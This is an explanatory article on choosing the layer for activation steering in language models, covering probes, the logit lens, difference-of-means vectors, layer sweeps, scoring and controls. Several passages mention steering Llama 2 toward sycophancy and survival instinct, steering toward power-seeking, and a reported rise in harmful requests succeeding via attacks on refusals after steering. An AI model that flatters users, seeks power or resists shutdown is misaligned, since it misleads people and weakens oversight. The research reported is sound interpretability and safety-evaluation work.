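# Choosing the layer for activation steering: where a concept is readable and where changing it changes the output

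## Layers, probes and steering vectors

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. While the model processes a text, a researcher adds a vector to its internal state at one layer, and all later layers compute on the altered state. A suitable vector can shift the output toward, for example, a topic, a sentiment or a more truthful answer. The choice of layer matters because a vector that works well at one layer may do nothing at another.

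Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in a cheerful tone. She can measure at which layers the model's internal state differs between cheerful and flat text. She can also measure at which layers pushing that state toward cheerfulness makes the replies more cheerful. The layers she finds may differ between the two measurements.

### The model as a running sum

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers per token and has 26 layers, or blocks. Each block takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

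h_l = h_(l−1) + block_l(h_(l−1))

Here h_0 is the vector for the token itself and h_l is the vector after layer l. The equation shows a single token position. One part of each block, attention, also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, which is how a word near the start of a sentence can affect the prediction at its end. After the last block, L, the model rescales the vector (a step called normalization) and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

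scores = W_U · Norm(h_L)

The result is a score for every possible next token. The model converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Expanding the recursion from the first layer to the last gives a sum: h_L = h_0 + block_1(h_0) + … + block_L(h_(L−1)). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running total, the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate. Each block takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output to the stream, where it stays unless a later block removes it.

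This structure makes steering possible. A researcher can add a vector to the sum at any layer, and the sum carries it forward. The vector then affects the output by two routes. It travels along the stream to the output matrix, and this direct contribution is simply additive up to the final normalization. It also enters the input of every later block and changes what those blocks add. This second effect is nonlinear and hard to predict, and later blocks may amplify or cancel the change. A vector added at layer 3 of 26 passes through far more blocks than one added at layer 23.

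Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers often give a layer's position as normalized depth, the layer's index divided by the index of the last layer. In a 28-layer model with layers numbered 0 to 27, layer 14 is at 0.52 and layer 20 is at 0.74. Some researchers count layers from zero and others from one, and some add the vector to a layer's input and others to its output, so "layer 14" in two papers can refer to points one or two layers apart.

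### Reading a concept from one layer

Suppose the developer collects a hundred questions and, for each, one cheerful and one flat reply. She runs the model over all two hundred replies and stores h_l at every layer. For each layer she then trains a linear probe, a classifier of the form

p(cheerful) = sigmoid(w_l · h_l + b_l)

where training sets the weights w_l and the constant b_l, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. She measures the probe's accuracy on replies that she held back from training. With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50%. Repeating this at every layer produces a curve, and the peak of the curve is the probe-best layer.

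Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique for networks that classify images. Their probes took measurements at many points in the network without influencing it. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.94 after the first residual block to 0.31 after the last. Deeper layers can't hold more information about the label than earlier ones, because further processing can't add information about the image. Alain and Bengio explained the drop in error by the form of the information, which deeper layers hold in a way that a linear rule can use.

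Likewise, high accuracy for the cheerful-tone probe at layer 14 means that cheerfulness is represented linearly there, but does not show that later layers use it. There is also little reason to expect the probe's accuracy to rise steadily with depth, as it did in ResNet-50. That network was trained to make the probed labels linearly separable at its last layer, whereas language models aren't trained to classify replies by cheerfulness.

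The logit lens is a second instrument, and it needs no training or labelled examples. It applies the model's own final steps to an intermediate vector, W_U · Norm(h_l), which gives the next-token scores that the model would produce if it stopped at layer l. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. After the words "The party was", the developer could check at each layer how "wonderful" ranks against "dull". Unlike a probe, which can detect cheerfulness in whatever direction it lies, the lens registers cheerfulness only once it raises the scores of particular words. The lens is also unreliable on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well for GPT-2, but that in BLOOM and OPT 125M its top token was often the input token in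 more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network. Their tuned lens reduces these errors with a learned correction for each layer.

### Changing a concept at one layer

The activations that trained the probe also yield a steering vector. The simplest one is the difference of means:

v_l = (mean of h_l over the cheerful replies) − (mean of h_l over the flat replies)

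Steering adds a multiple of that vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

h_l ← h_l + α v_l

The steering strength is α. At α = 1 the addition equals the full difference between the two means, at α = 0 the model is unsteered, and a negative α pushes toward flatness. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, also define the vector as a difference between means, using pairs of replies that share a prompt so that the subject matter cancels out and mostly the behaviour remains. When the reply is a single answer letter, the activation at that letter is the obvious one to use. Free text has no obvious choice, so they compare three options: an average over all tokens of the reply, the last token of the reply, and the last token before the reply begins. Far less data can be enough. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation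 Engineering*, built a vector from one pair of prompts by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love".

Each layer l has its own difference of means, v_l, so moving the intervention from layer 10 to layer 20 normally changes the vector as well as the location.

The developer tests the vector by having the steered model answer neutral questions and counting the replies her judges call cheerful. The steering effect is the change in this count from the unsteered model. Repeating the test at each layer is called a layer sweep, and it produces a second curve. The steer-best layer is the one with the largest steering effect among the settings that still produce acceptable text.

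Values of α are not comparable across papers because papers scale the steering vector differently. Hundia and colleagues multiply the raw difference of means by factors from 1 to 10. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) scale the vector to a fixed fraction of the length of h_l, 0.12 in their main experiments. The second method is better suited to a sweep across layers because it keeps the size of the change comparable from layer to layer. With a raw vector, the same α can change the activations slightly at one layer and greatly at another.

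### Two curves and a habit of looking at one

The probe curve takes little compute, because one pass of the model over the labelled examples gives the activations for every layer, and each probe trains quickly. The steering curve takes much more, because every combination of layer and strength has to be run and scored separately. Hundia and colleagues swept 22 layers at five strengths for a multiple-choice test, which makes 110 steered runs for one behaviour on one model, or 1,650 for the five behaviours and three models they studied. They also note that the best layer often differs between behaviours and between models, so a new behaviour or model needs a new sweep.

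Researchers therefore use two shortcuts to choose a layer. One is to steer at the layer where a probe reads the concept best, which assumes that a concept is easiest to change where it is easiest to read. Wang and colleagues describe this assumption as rarely stated and almost never tested. The other is to steer at the middle of the network, which Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, calls the standard heuristic. Both shortcuts originated in steering work from 2023, but in each case the original researchers did something more careful than the shortcut.

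The practice of using probe accuracy to choose where to steer goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to make Meta's language model LLaMA-7B more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues started from a 40% difference between the accuracy of a probe on the model's activations and the accuracy of the model's own answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They ranked attention heads rather than layers, training a separate probe on each one. Attention heads are the parallel units within a block that bring in information from other token positions. Many heads gave probe accuracies no better than chance, while the best, the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. They selected the most accurate heads and pushed their outputs in the truthful direction at every generated token.

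Li and colleagues used probe accuracy only to rank the heads. They chose the number of heads and the steering strength by sweeping both and scoring the model's answers, settling on 48 heads and a strength of 15 standard deviations along the truthful direction. On a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, LLaMA-7B reached 42.3% when they steered the selected heads, 35.4% when they steered all heads at once and 30.5% without steering. The ranking helped, but they did not compare it with a ranking based on the effect of steering each head, so the results do not show that probe accuracy finds the best heads. When they steered along the probe's weight vector instead of the difference of means, the score was only 34.8%, even though they tuned the strength separately for each direction. This is evidence against treating reading and steering as one operation.

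The habit of steering at the middle layers dates back to Turner and colleagues, who wrote that intervening there is most effective, "as expected from past work". They also searched for the layer, usually trying layers 6 to 24 along with a range of strengths. Their published sweep gives the claim little support, because the effect peaked well before the middle. They steered GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, toward weddings and counted completions that contained wedding-related words. The vector already worked at the first layer, and its effect rose until layer 6, at a normalized depth of about 0.13, then declined. At the peak, more than 90% of completions were on topic, against about 2% without steering.

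The layer 6 result comes from one vector on one old model, with a measure that counts words, so it would be a mistake to replace "use the middle" with "use layer 6". It does show how following a convention can hide exceptions to it. Hundia and colleagues began their sweep at layer 10 because earlier work had found low steerability in the first and last layers. The choice is reasonable and saves many runs, but a sweep that starts there cannot find a peak at layer 6. Turner and colleagues also reported that good settings were stable in practice, so users need not repeat the search for each new use. This is hard to reconcile with the variation between behaviours and models that later authors describe.

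### What a badly chosen layer can hide

The main risk for a researcher is a false negative. Suppose the developer steers toward cheerfulness at layer 14, because the probe's accuracy peaked there, and the replies don't become more cheerful. She might conclude that the model has no usable representation of cheerfulness, or that steering can't change tone. Either conclusion may be wrong, because the same procedure might have worked at layer 20.

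Billa took prompts whose correct answer is London and steered two small models, Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, toward "Paris". The vector had no effect on either model at the middle layer, but it redirected the completions at a late layer, the 22nd in Gemma. Testing only the middle layer would have wrongly suggested that the concept couldn't be steered. Wang and colleagues found that, in one model, steering an emotion at the layer where a probe read it best did no better than adding a random vector. They suspect that much of the published literature has underestimated steering because it was tested at the wrong layers. Checking this conjecture would mean rerunning those experiments at other layers.

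Using one fixed layer can also distort comparisons. If a study steers for cheerfulness and formality at the same layer and only cheerfulness responds, the concepts may differ in how easily they can be steered, or the layer may suit cheerfulness better. Similarly, if a study compares two steering methods at a layer tuned for the first, the first may do better because of the layer. A failure at layer 14 is evidence about one vector at that layer and at the strengths tried. A claim that the model cannot be steered toward the concept also needs results from other layers.

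## Measuring how well each layer separates a concept

A separability curve gives each layer a score for how well a linear rule tells examples with the concept from examples without it. The developer has to choose which examples to compare, which token to read them at, which examples to hold back for testing and which score to use, and each choice can change which layer scores highest.

### Examples, token position and held-out data

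The most useful examples come in pairs that differ in the concept and little else. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions about 36 behaviours. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun made two copies of it, one ending in the letter of the impatient choice and one in the letter of the patient choice, and recorded the activation at that letter. The copies are identical up to that point, so topic and wording can't separate the classes. If the impatient choice were always B, the letter itself could separate them, so the impatient choice has to be A in some questions and B in others.

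What the curve measures depends on the token position. At the last token of the prompt, the model hasn't written anything yet, so a probe can detect only the question and whatever the model has already computed about its reply. At an answer letter or the end of a reply, the probe is applied to text that already contains the concept. Averaging activations over the reply suits a concept present throughout the text, but dilutes one confined to a few words.

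Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared token positions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and positive and negative Yelp reviews. Their score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Averaging over the tokens instead of using only the last one lowered the score by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and raised it by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, though the gains for sentiment could be due to chance. When they applied a direction fitted at the last token to every token and kept the highest result, the score fell by 0.04 to 0.10. A probe fitted at one position may therefore work poorly at others.

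The best token position also depends on how much data there is. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the last token worked best with 100 labelled examples, while a learned weighting of the last several positions worked better with 10,000. The developer has two hundred replies, so the last token is a reasonable place to start.

Five-fold cross-validation is a common way to hold back replies for testing. It trains the probe on four fifths of the examples, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been the test set. This gives each layer an average score and a spread across the folds. All replies to one question should be in the same fold, because otherwise the probe can score higher from having seen the question in training. TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question, so Sadeghi and Becker split it by question.

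### Four scores and what each one ignores

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that fall on the right side of the probe's threshold. It depends on how common each class is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) probed Qwen3-1.7B just before it either refused a question or answered it wrongly. The probe's accuracy was 89.4%, but 73.2% of the cases were wrong answers, so always predicting "wrong answer" would be 73.2% accurate. Accuracy also ignores distance from the threshold, so a narrow miss counts as much as a wide one.

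AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. It needs no threshold and does not depend on the proportion of examples in each class. It uses only the order of the scores, so once the classes stop overlapping it stays at 1, even if they move further apart at later layers.

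The Fisher ratio compares the distance between the classes with the spread inside them. For a direction w, with class means μ₁ and μ₀ and average within-class covariance Σ, it is

F(w) = (w · μ₁ − w · μ₀)² / (wᵀ Σ w)

The direction with the highest ratio is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which is the mean difference with less weight on directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. The ratio uses only means and variances, so it misses any difference in the shape of the two distributions. Finding this direction also requires inverting Σ, but a covariance matrix estimated from two hundred replies in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker add a constant to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) avoids the inverse by dividing the squared length of the mean difference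 by the total variance of both classes, but this ratio counts variation in every direction, including those unrelated to the concept.

The discriminability index d′ is an older measure from the study of signal detection, which Braun brought to steering vectors. He draws a line through the two class means, projects every activation onto it and computes

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √(½(s₁² + s₀²))

where m₁ and m₀ are the means of the projected classes and s₁² and s₀² their variances. He scales the line so that the class without the concept has its mean at −1 and the class with it at +1. If the spread within the classes is 0.65 on this scale, d′ is 2 / 0.65, or about 3.1. With equally large classes, d′ is the square root of the Fisher ratio along the mean difference.

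If both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, each score can be calculated from the others. A d′ of 3.1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.985, and a threshold halfway between the means classifies about 94% of examples correctly. Increasing d′ to 4 puts the classes almost a third further apart relative to their spread, but raises the AUROC by little more than 0.01, to 0.998. This makes d′ useful for ranking layers whose AUROC is already close to 1.

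d′ ignores information off the line between the class means, so it can understate how well a layer separates a concept. Suppose one number in the activation, x, averages +1 for cheerful replies and −1 for flat ones, but also varies with the length of the reply, which gives it a standard deviation of 3 within each class. A second number, y, varies with length in the same way but not with cheerfulness. The class means differ only in x, so d′ is 2/3, and a threshold on x classifies 63% of replies correctly. A probe can learn to compute x − y, which cancels the effect of length. If the remaining standard deviation is 0.3, the probe classifies nearly every reply correctly.

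The same gap appears in real activations. At a layer slightly before the middle of each model, Sadeghi and Becker obtained an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 with the best direction they tried and 0.60 to 0.89 with the plain mean difference. Hundia and colleagues' d′ therefore measures something different from a probe's accuracy, and the layers that rank highest on one may not rank highest on the other.

Hundia and colleagues also compute d′ on the same activations that produced the steering vector. This requires no extra compute, but it inflates d′ because the line through the two sample means also reflects chance differences between them. If the activations were pure noise, spread equally over the 4,096 dimensions of Braun's model, with 250 examples per class, the true d′ would be zero, but the value measured on those examples would be about √(2 × 4096 / 250), or 5.7. Real activations vary mainly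 along far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it can still differ between layers. Projecting held-out examples onto the line removes it.

### Why the peak is often poorly determined

Sadeghi and Becker measured AUROC at ten depths in each of their three models. Besides truthfulness and sentiment, they probed for "unknown", meaning that none of the model's six attempts at a factual question was correct. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, include these:

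| Layer | Truthfulness | Sentiment | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.915 | 0.782 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.957 | 0.888 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.911 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.915 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.977 | 0.918 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.970 | 0.919 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.963 | 0.917 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.964 | 0.921 |

AUROC rises substantially over the early layers and is nearly flat after that. From three eighths of the depth upward, it varied by at most 0.04 for every model and concept. For "unknown", the best layer in the table is 28, near the end of the network, but it beats layer 14 by only 0.006, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.913 to 0.929 at layer 28 and 0.906 to 0.923 at layer 14). A developer who picks the layer with the highest AUROC would steer at layer 28, but with another sample of questions she might have picked a layer in the middle of the network.

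Two layers can differ in how well they separate a concept even when the intervals around their scores overlap. Both layers are scored on the same examples, so an easy set of questions raises both scores, and an interval for the difference between them is a more sensitive test. To get one, a researcher can resample the held-out questions with replacement, recompute the score at every layer, and repeat this a thousand times. The repetitions also show how often each layer scores highest. If the highest-scoring layer varies between layers 12 and 28, the finding is a range of layers rather than a single best layer.

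Small datasets make the problem worse. Kazei trained a probe on 153 obscure questions to predict whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer them correctly. Accuracy peaked at layer 7, but layers 1 to 28 were all within one standard deviation of the peak, measured across folds. Kazei concludes that the peak is not evidence about depth. With all 784 questions, accuracy peaked at layer 18, and layers 10 to 28 were still within one standard deviation. The highest of 29 noisy scores is also biased upward, because chance has usually raised it. Choosing the layer on one part of the held-out data and reporting its score on another part removes this bias.

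The same caution applies to the layer where Wang and colleagues' probes do best, which is layer 27 in their main model. They trained emotion probes on audio or images and tested them on text, and layer 27 has the highest average of the two transfer scores. At about 56% accuracy on 125 text examples, with five emotions to choose from, sampling error alone is around 4 percentage points for each score. A probe trained on text might also do best at a different layer.

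Some curves show clear differences between layers, and more data can settle small ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* places the best layer for a truthfulness dataset at 64% to 80% of the depth in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labels, that layer's probe error was 0.018 to 0.085 lower than the last layer's. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the AUROC for predicting correct answers rose from 0.52 at layer 0 to 0.92 at layer 23. Results like these justify excluding the first layers, or preferring an intermediate layer to the last, but they don't show which of several neighbouring layers is best.

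### High scores for the wrong reason

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the concept. Kazei tested for this by training classifiers on features of the questions, such as words, length, year and subject, without the model's activations. One version also used a label for each question's expected difficulty. On all 784 questions, the probe predicted correct answers with 82.4% accuracy, 12.4 points above always guessing the majority class. The classifier with the difficulty label reached 80.0%, so the activations added only 2.4 points. Without that label, the best classifier reached 77.9%. On the obscure questions, a classifier that used only the question text beat the probe, 83.0% to 80.5%. The activations helped more in distinguishing upcoming refusals from wrong answers, where the probe led by 7.4 points.

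Paired examples reduce this problem but don't remove it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares clean and corrupted versions of the same problems, but the corrupted value still differs from the clean one in its digits, size or length. As a test, the researchers leave one type of error out of training and check whether the probe still detects it.

Differences in answer format can give a probe a perfect score. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B on three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed the influence of data source, number of answer options and response length. Their conclusion that format explains all of the separation is too strong, because each type of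 reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the influence of the source also removed any real difference between the types. The experiment does show that a perfect score on such data is not evidence that the probe detects the intended concept.

A probe can also appear to succeed just because the activations have many dimensions. A linear rule can almost always separate 200 activations in 2,304 dimensions perfectly, even with random labels, so accuracy on the training examples doesn't show that a layer separates the concept. The probe can also fit noise, which makes it less accurate on new examples. In *The Confidence Manifold*, performance got worse with more than 16 dimensions. Kazei compresses the activations to 16 dimensions before training and fits the compression on the training folds only, so that no information leaks from the test examples.

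Several controls help, and they rule out different things:

- Shuffled labels show what the procedure yields when there is nothing to find. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), researchers used 200 shuffled runs to test a probe for prompts on which a 70-billion-parameter model derails, and from layer 16 onward the real accuracy beat all of them. This excludes chance but not surface cues, because shuffling breaks the link to the cues as well.
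- A control task, an idea from Hewitt and Liang (2019), gives every word an arbitrary label and asks the probe to learn it. A probe that does almost as well on this task as on the real one may only be memorising words. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, applies the same idea to individual neurons, by subtracting their response to the same token in another role, such as the word "for" inside a comment instead of a program loop.
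- A second model can show how much is readable from the prompt alone. The *From Behavior to Mechanism* researchers trained the same probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced the responses in question. It reached 0.72, against a plateau of 0.83 to 0.87 in the large model, so much of the apparent signal was in the prompts.
- A second dataset tests whether the probe has learned something general. Kazei moved correctness probes between three question sets without retraining them. In Llama 3.2 3B, they kept about 81% of their margin over the majority class, while in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B the transfer collapsed.

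The developer should run these controls at every layer she is considering, because a surface cue may be readable at different layers than the concept. A probe for reply length might peak at layer 5 and one for cheerfulness at layer 16. A probe that picks up both could peak at either layer.

If the controls don't explain the score at layer 14, cheerfulness is linearly readable there, at the token position she read. A low score would not mean the information is absent, since it could be present in a nonlinear form or at another token.

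## Measuring where steering changes the output

A separability curve shows where activations differ between cheerful and flat replies. To find out where a push toward cheerfulness changes the replies, the developer needs a layer sweep:

1. Split the prompts into one set for building vectors, one for validation and one for the final test.
2. Compute a steering vector at every layer from the first set.
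3. Choose a grid of strengths, including zero.
4. Steer at one layer and one strength at a time while the model answers the validation prompts.
5. Score the answers for cheerfulness and for quality.
6. Choose the layer and the strength together.
7. Run the chosen setting once on the test prompts, alongside the unsteered model and a random vector, and report that result.

Many published sweeps skip some of these steps, which can shift the peak of the steering curve or make it look higher than it is.

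### The sweeps on Llama 2

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited under the name Rimsky) ran a layer sweep that later papers still use as a model. They tested seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including refusal, survival instinct and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). For each behaviour and layer, they computed a steering vector as the difference of means at the answer letter of multiple-choice questions. They added each vector at its own layer with multipliers of −1 and +1, and measured how the probability of the answer matching the behaviour changed on 50 held-out questions. The effect was largest at and around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40, the best layer was usually 14 or 15.

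Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, repeated the sweep for refusal and added the 70-billion-parameter model. Steering had the largest effect about 40% of the way through the layers. The effect shrank as the models grew, and they suspect that the additional computation in a larger model outweighs the vector's effect. But they tested only one steering strength per layer, so the steering may just have been too weak for the larger models.

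An ordinary sweep uses a different vector at each layer, so a weak effect at layer 8 can mean that changing layer 8 has little effect on the output or that its vector is poor. To separate these explanations, Panickssery and colleagues added the layer-13 vector at other layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. The effect was larger at some earlier layers than at layer 13, and it dropped steeply around layer 17. Adding a good vector at some early layers therefore changes the output more than the ordinary sweep indicates. This may be partly because activations are usually smaller at earlier layers, so the same vector changes them proportionally more.

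They also used the same 50 questions to choose the layer and to report the effect, which biases the peak upward, as it does for probe scores. Suppose the developer tests 26 layers at five strengths, with 50 prompts per setting, and every setting truly gives 30% cheerful replies. Each score then has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 130 settings would appear to give about 47%. Reusing the same prompts for every setting makes the errors similar and reduces the inflation, but she needs fresh prompts to find out how much remains. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests whether settings chosen under a limit on lost capability hold up in an independent confirmation.

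### Comparable strengths at different layers

To compare layers fairly, the developer has to know how large the added vector is relative to the activation it changes:

r_l = α ‖v_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. Suppose a typical activation has length 20 at layer 5 and 200 at layer 25, while the raw difference of means has length 2 at layer 5 and 40 at layer 25. Three ways of setting the strength then give very different sweeps:

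| Vector added | Relative size at layer 5 | Relative size at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference of means, α = 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Length 10 at every layer | 50% | 5% |
| 12% of the local activation length | 12% | 12% |

A vector of the same length might ruin the text at layer 5 and do nothing at layer 25, making both layers look unsuitable. Panickssery and colleagues did not rescale their vectors between layers because they wanted to keep the lengths that came from the activations. They acknowledge that this could have skewed their choice of layer, because they compared layers using one multiplier and tried others only at the layer that performed best.

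Later papers adjust steering strength for the size of the activations in different ways. *How Far Can You Steer?* replaces α with a strength that accounts for the scale of the residual stream when it compares layers. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) halved the multiplier they used in training from 0.5 to 0.25 for the largest of their three models because its activations were larger at the chosen layer.

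Even with scaled vectors, testing each layer at a single strength is not enough, because the text may break down at different strengths at different layers. The developer should test each layer over a range of strengths, from one that does almost nothing to one that visibly damages the text. If a layer's best result is at the end of the range, she should extend the range before comparing that layer with others.

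### Scoring a token or a whole reply

The score that takes the least compute uses only the next token. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at three layers each, for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. At ten strengths from 0.25 to 5, they computed the probability of a target token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, minus that of an opposing token at the first position of the reply. This needs one pass of the model per prompt and no judge, and it can detect changes too small to alter the text.

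A sweep that scores only the first token can also miss changes that matter. Azizi and colleagues removed a small component from each steering vector, in directions where slight changes have large and erratic effects. This barely changed the next-token scores, but when classifiers scored free text on 50 completions, the altered vector beat the original in all 25 conditions tested.

They also report that the ordinary difference of means steered in the wrong direction at most layers on three of the four tasks. But their formula for the next-token shift doesn't include the unsteered model's score. If steering raises "Great" from far less likely than the opposing token to slightly less likely, the result is still negative and counts as a failure. Subtracting the unsteered score from the steered one avoids this.

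Multiple-choice scores have a similar weakness. Panickssery and colleagues report that steering at layer 13 changed all seven behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter model when it picked between two answers. When the model wrote free text, steering barely changed GPT-4's average rating for refusal, which was 4.60 with the vector subtracted and 4.62 both without steering and with the vector added. Because the developer wants cheerful replies, she should use a next-token score only to discard layers, if at all, and compare the remaining layers on full replies.

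Scoring free text requires a judge, usually another language model, and the choice of judge can affect the result. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), Robertson, Zhu and colleagues had three models rate the same steered replies for 20 concepts. The average concept score out of 100 was 59.2 from Gemma 3 12B, 47.7 from GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 from Nova 2 Lite. The same setting (layer and strength) scored highest with all three judges for 9 concepts, while for 4 concepts each judge had a different top setting. The judges' best scores for each concept still correlated at 0.90 or more, which suggests that their rankings mostly differed among settings of nearly equal quality. The same judge should therefore score the whole sweep, and a small lead for one layer should be checked with a second judge.

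The score also depends on which token positions the researcher steers. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, and Li and Kasneci added it at every position, including the prompt. *Where to Steer* (2026) adds it only at the last token position. The same α is a much larger intervention at two hundred positions than at one, which is another reason not to compare strengths across papers. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering fewer, well-chosen positions might allow a larger change before the text degrades. Whichever positions the researcher chooses, she should use the same ones throughout the sweep.

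### Random vectors and side effects

Any large change to a model's activations can change what it writes. To test whether the steering vector's direction matters, and not just its length, the developer adds random vectors of the same length at the same layer and compares the results. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so adding a random vector barely moves the activations along the concept's direction. The developer needs several random vectors per layer because a single one may have an unusually small or large effect on the output.

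A random vector is a lenient control because it lies mostly outside the few directions along which real activations vary, so it may affect later layers less than any meaningful vector would. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as formality, is a stricter control. If it makes the replies as cheerful as the cheerfulness vector does, the effect is not specific to the cheerfulness vector.

An average can also hide prompts on which steering backfires. Azizi and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that steering moved the behaviour in the wrong direction on 30% to 50% of inputs. The share of prompts on which this happens is worth reporting for each layer, alongside the mean.

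Fluency is the most common measure of side effects, since a heavily steered model may repeat itself or stop making sense. Knowledge tests can detect subtler damage. When Panickssery and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter model at layer 14, the average probability it gave to correct answers on the MMLU knowledge benchmark ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, compared with 0.63 without steering. The drop to 0.57, which came from subtracting the hallucination vector, would matter in many applications, though they consider the overall effect on capabilities minimal.

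Li and Kasneci found that steering can make a model comply with more harmful requests, which neither measure would detect. They steered three models toward corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, then tested them with harmful requests, most of them wrapped in attacks designed to get past refusals. At α = 1, the average success rate of these requests rose from 24.5% to 35.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.5% to 12.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Developers should therefore test refusals at the chosen setting before deploying a steered model. Li and Kasneci tested one layer per model, so it is unknown whether steering at another layer would have had the same behavioural effect with less harm.

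### Rules for choosing a setting

Suppose the developer's sweep leaves three candidates, each at its own best strength. The middle columns give the change in the share of cheerful replies, in percentage points:

| Layer | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +22 | −20 | 4.4 |
| 16 | +38 | −12 | 4.1 |
| 20 | +51 | −9 | 2.9 |

Choosing the layer with the largest effect gives layer 20. *Where to Steer* uses this rule for its fixed-layer baseline, testing every layer for each behaviour and keeping the one with the highest average effect. Without a check on output quality, this simple rule can select a setting that produces cheerful but incoherent text.

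Choosing the layer with the most balanced effect in both directions gives layer 12. Li and Kasneci describe this rule in their appendix, and they chose layer 13 for Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 30 for Qwen2.5-14B. Elsewhere in the appendix, they say they chose the layer with the strongest effect, which can be a different layer. A balanced effect is useful if the developer wants to increase and decrease a behaviour with one vector. Choosing for balance also helps avoid layers where adding and subtracting the vector move the score in the same direction. In Panickssery and colleagues' larger model, for example, the probability of sycophantic answers at layer 13 was 0.63 without steering, and fell to 0.56 when they subtracted the vector and to 0.60 when they added it.

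Balance alone can favour weak layers, since effects of +2 and −2 are better balanced than +30 and −40. It also works badly for a behaviour already near its limit. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering toward it in all three Llama 2 models. They suggest that safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. A better rule is to choose the layer where the smaller of the two effects, ignoring sign, is largest.

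With a minimum fluency of 3.5, the largest effect is at layer 16. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) uses the same threshold to set the strength, taking the highest α at which average fluency stays at or above 3.5 in both directions. It chooses the layer separately for each trait, based on how the next token responds to weak steering on neutral prompts. This can select a layer that responds strongly to weak steering but loses fluency at a relatively low strength, while another layer might allow a larger effect within the limit. Applying the fluency limit to every combination of layer and strength avoids this problem.

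The quality limit suits the developer's purpose best. She wants the most cheerful replies that are still good, and setting a threshold requires her to specify how much damage she accepts. She should set it before looking at the results.

### Searching over layer and strength together

A full sweep of free text is expensive. Robertson and colleagues needed about four minutes to generate 100 replies with Gemma-2-2B and half a minute to judge them. At that rate, its 26 layers at nine strengths would take over 17 hours for a single concept. They instead treated steering with one vector as a search for the layer l and strength α that maximize a utility:

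U(l, α) = ½ (concept score + coherence score)

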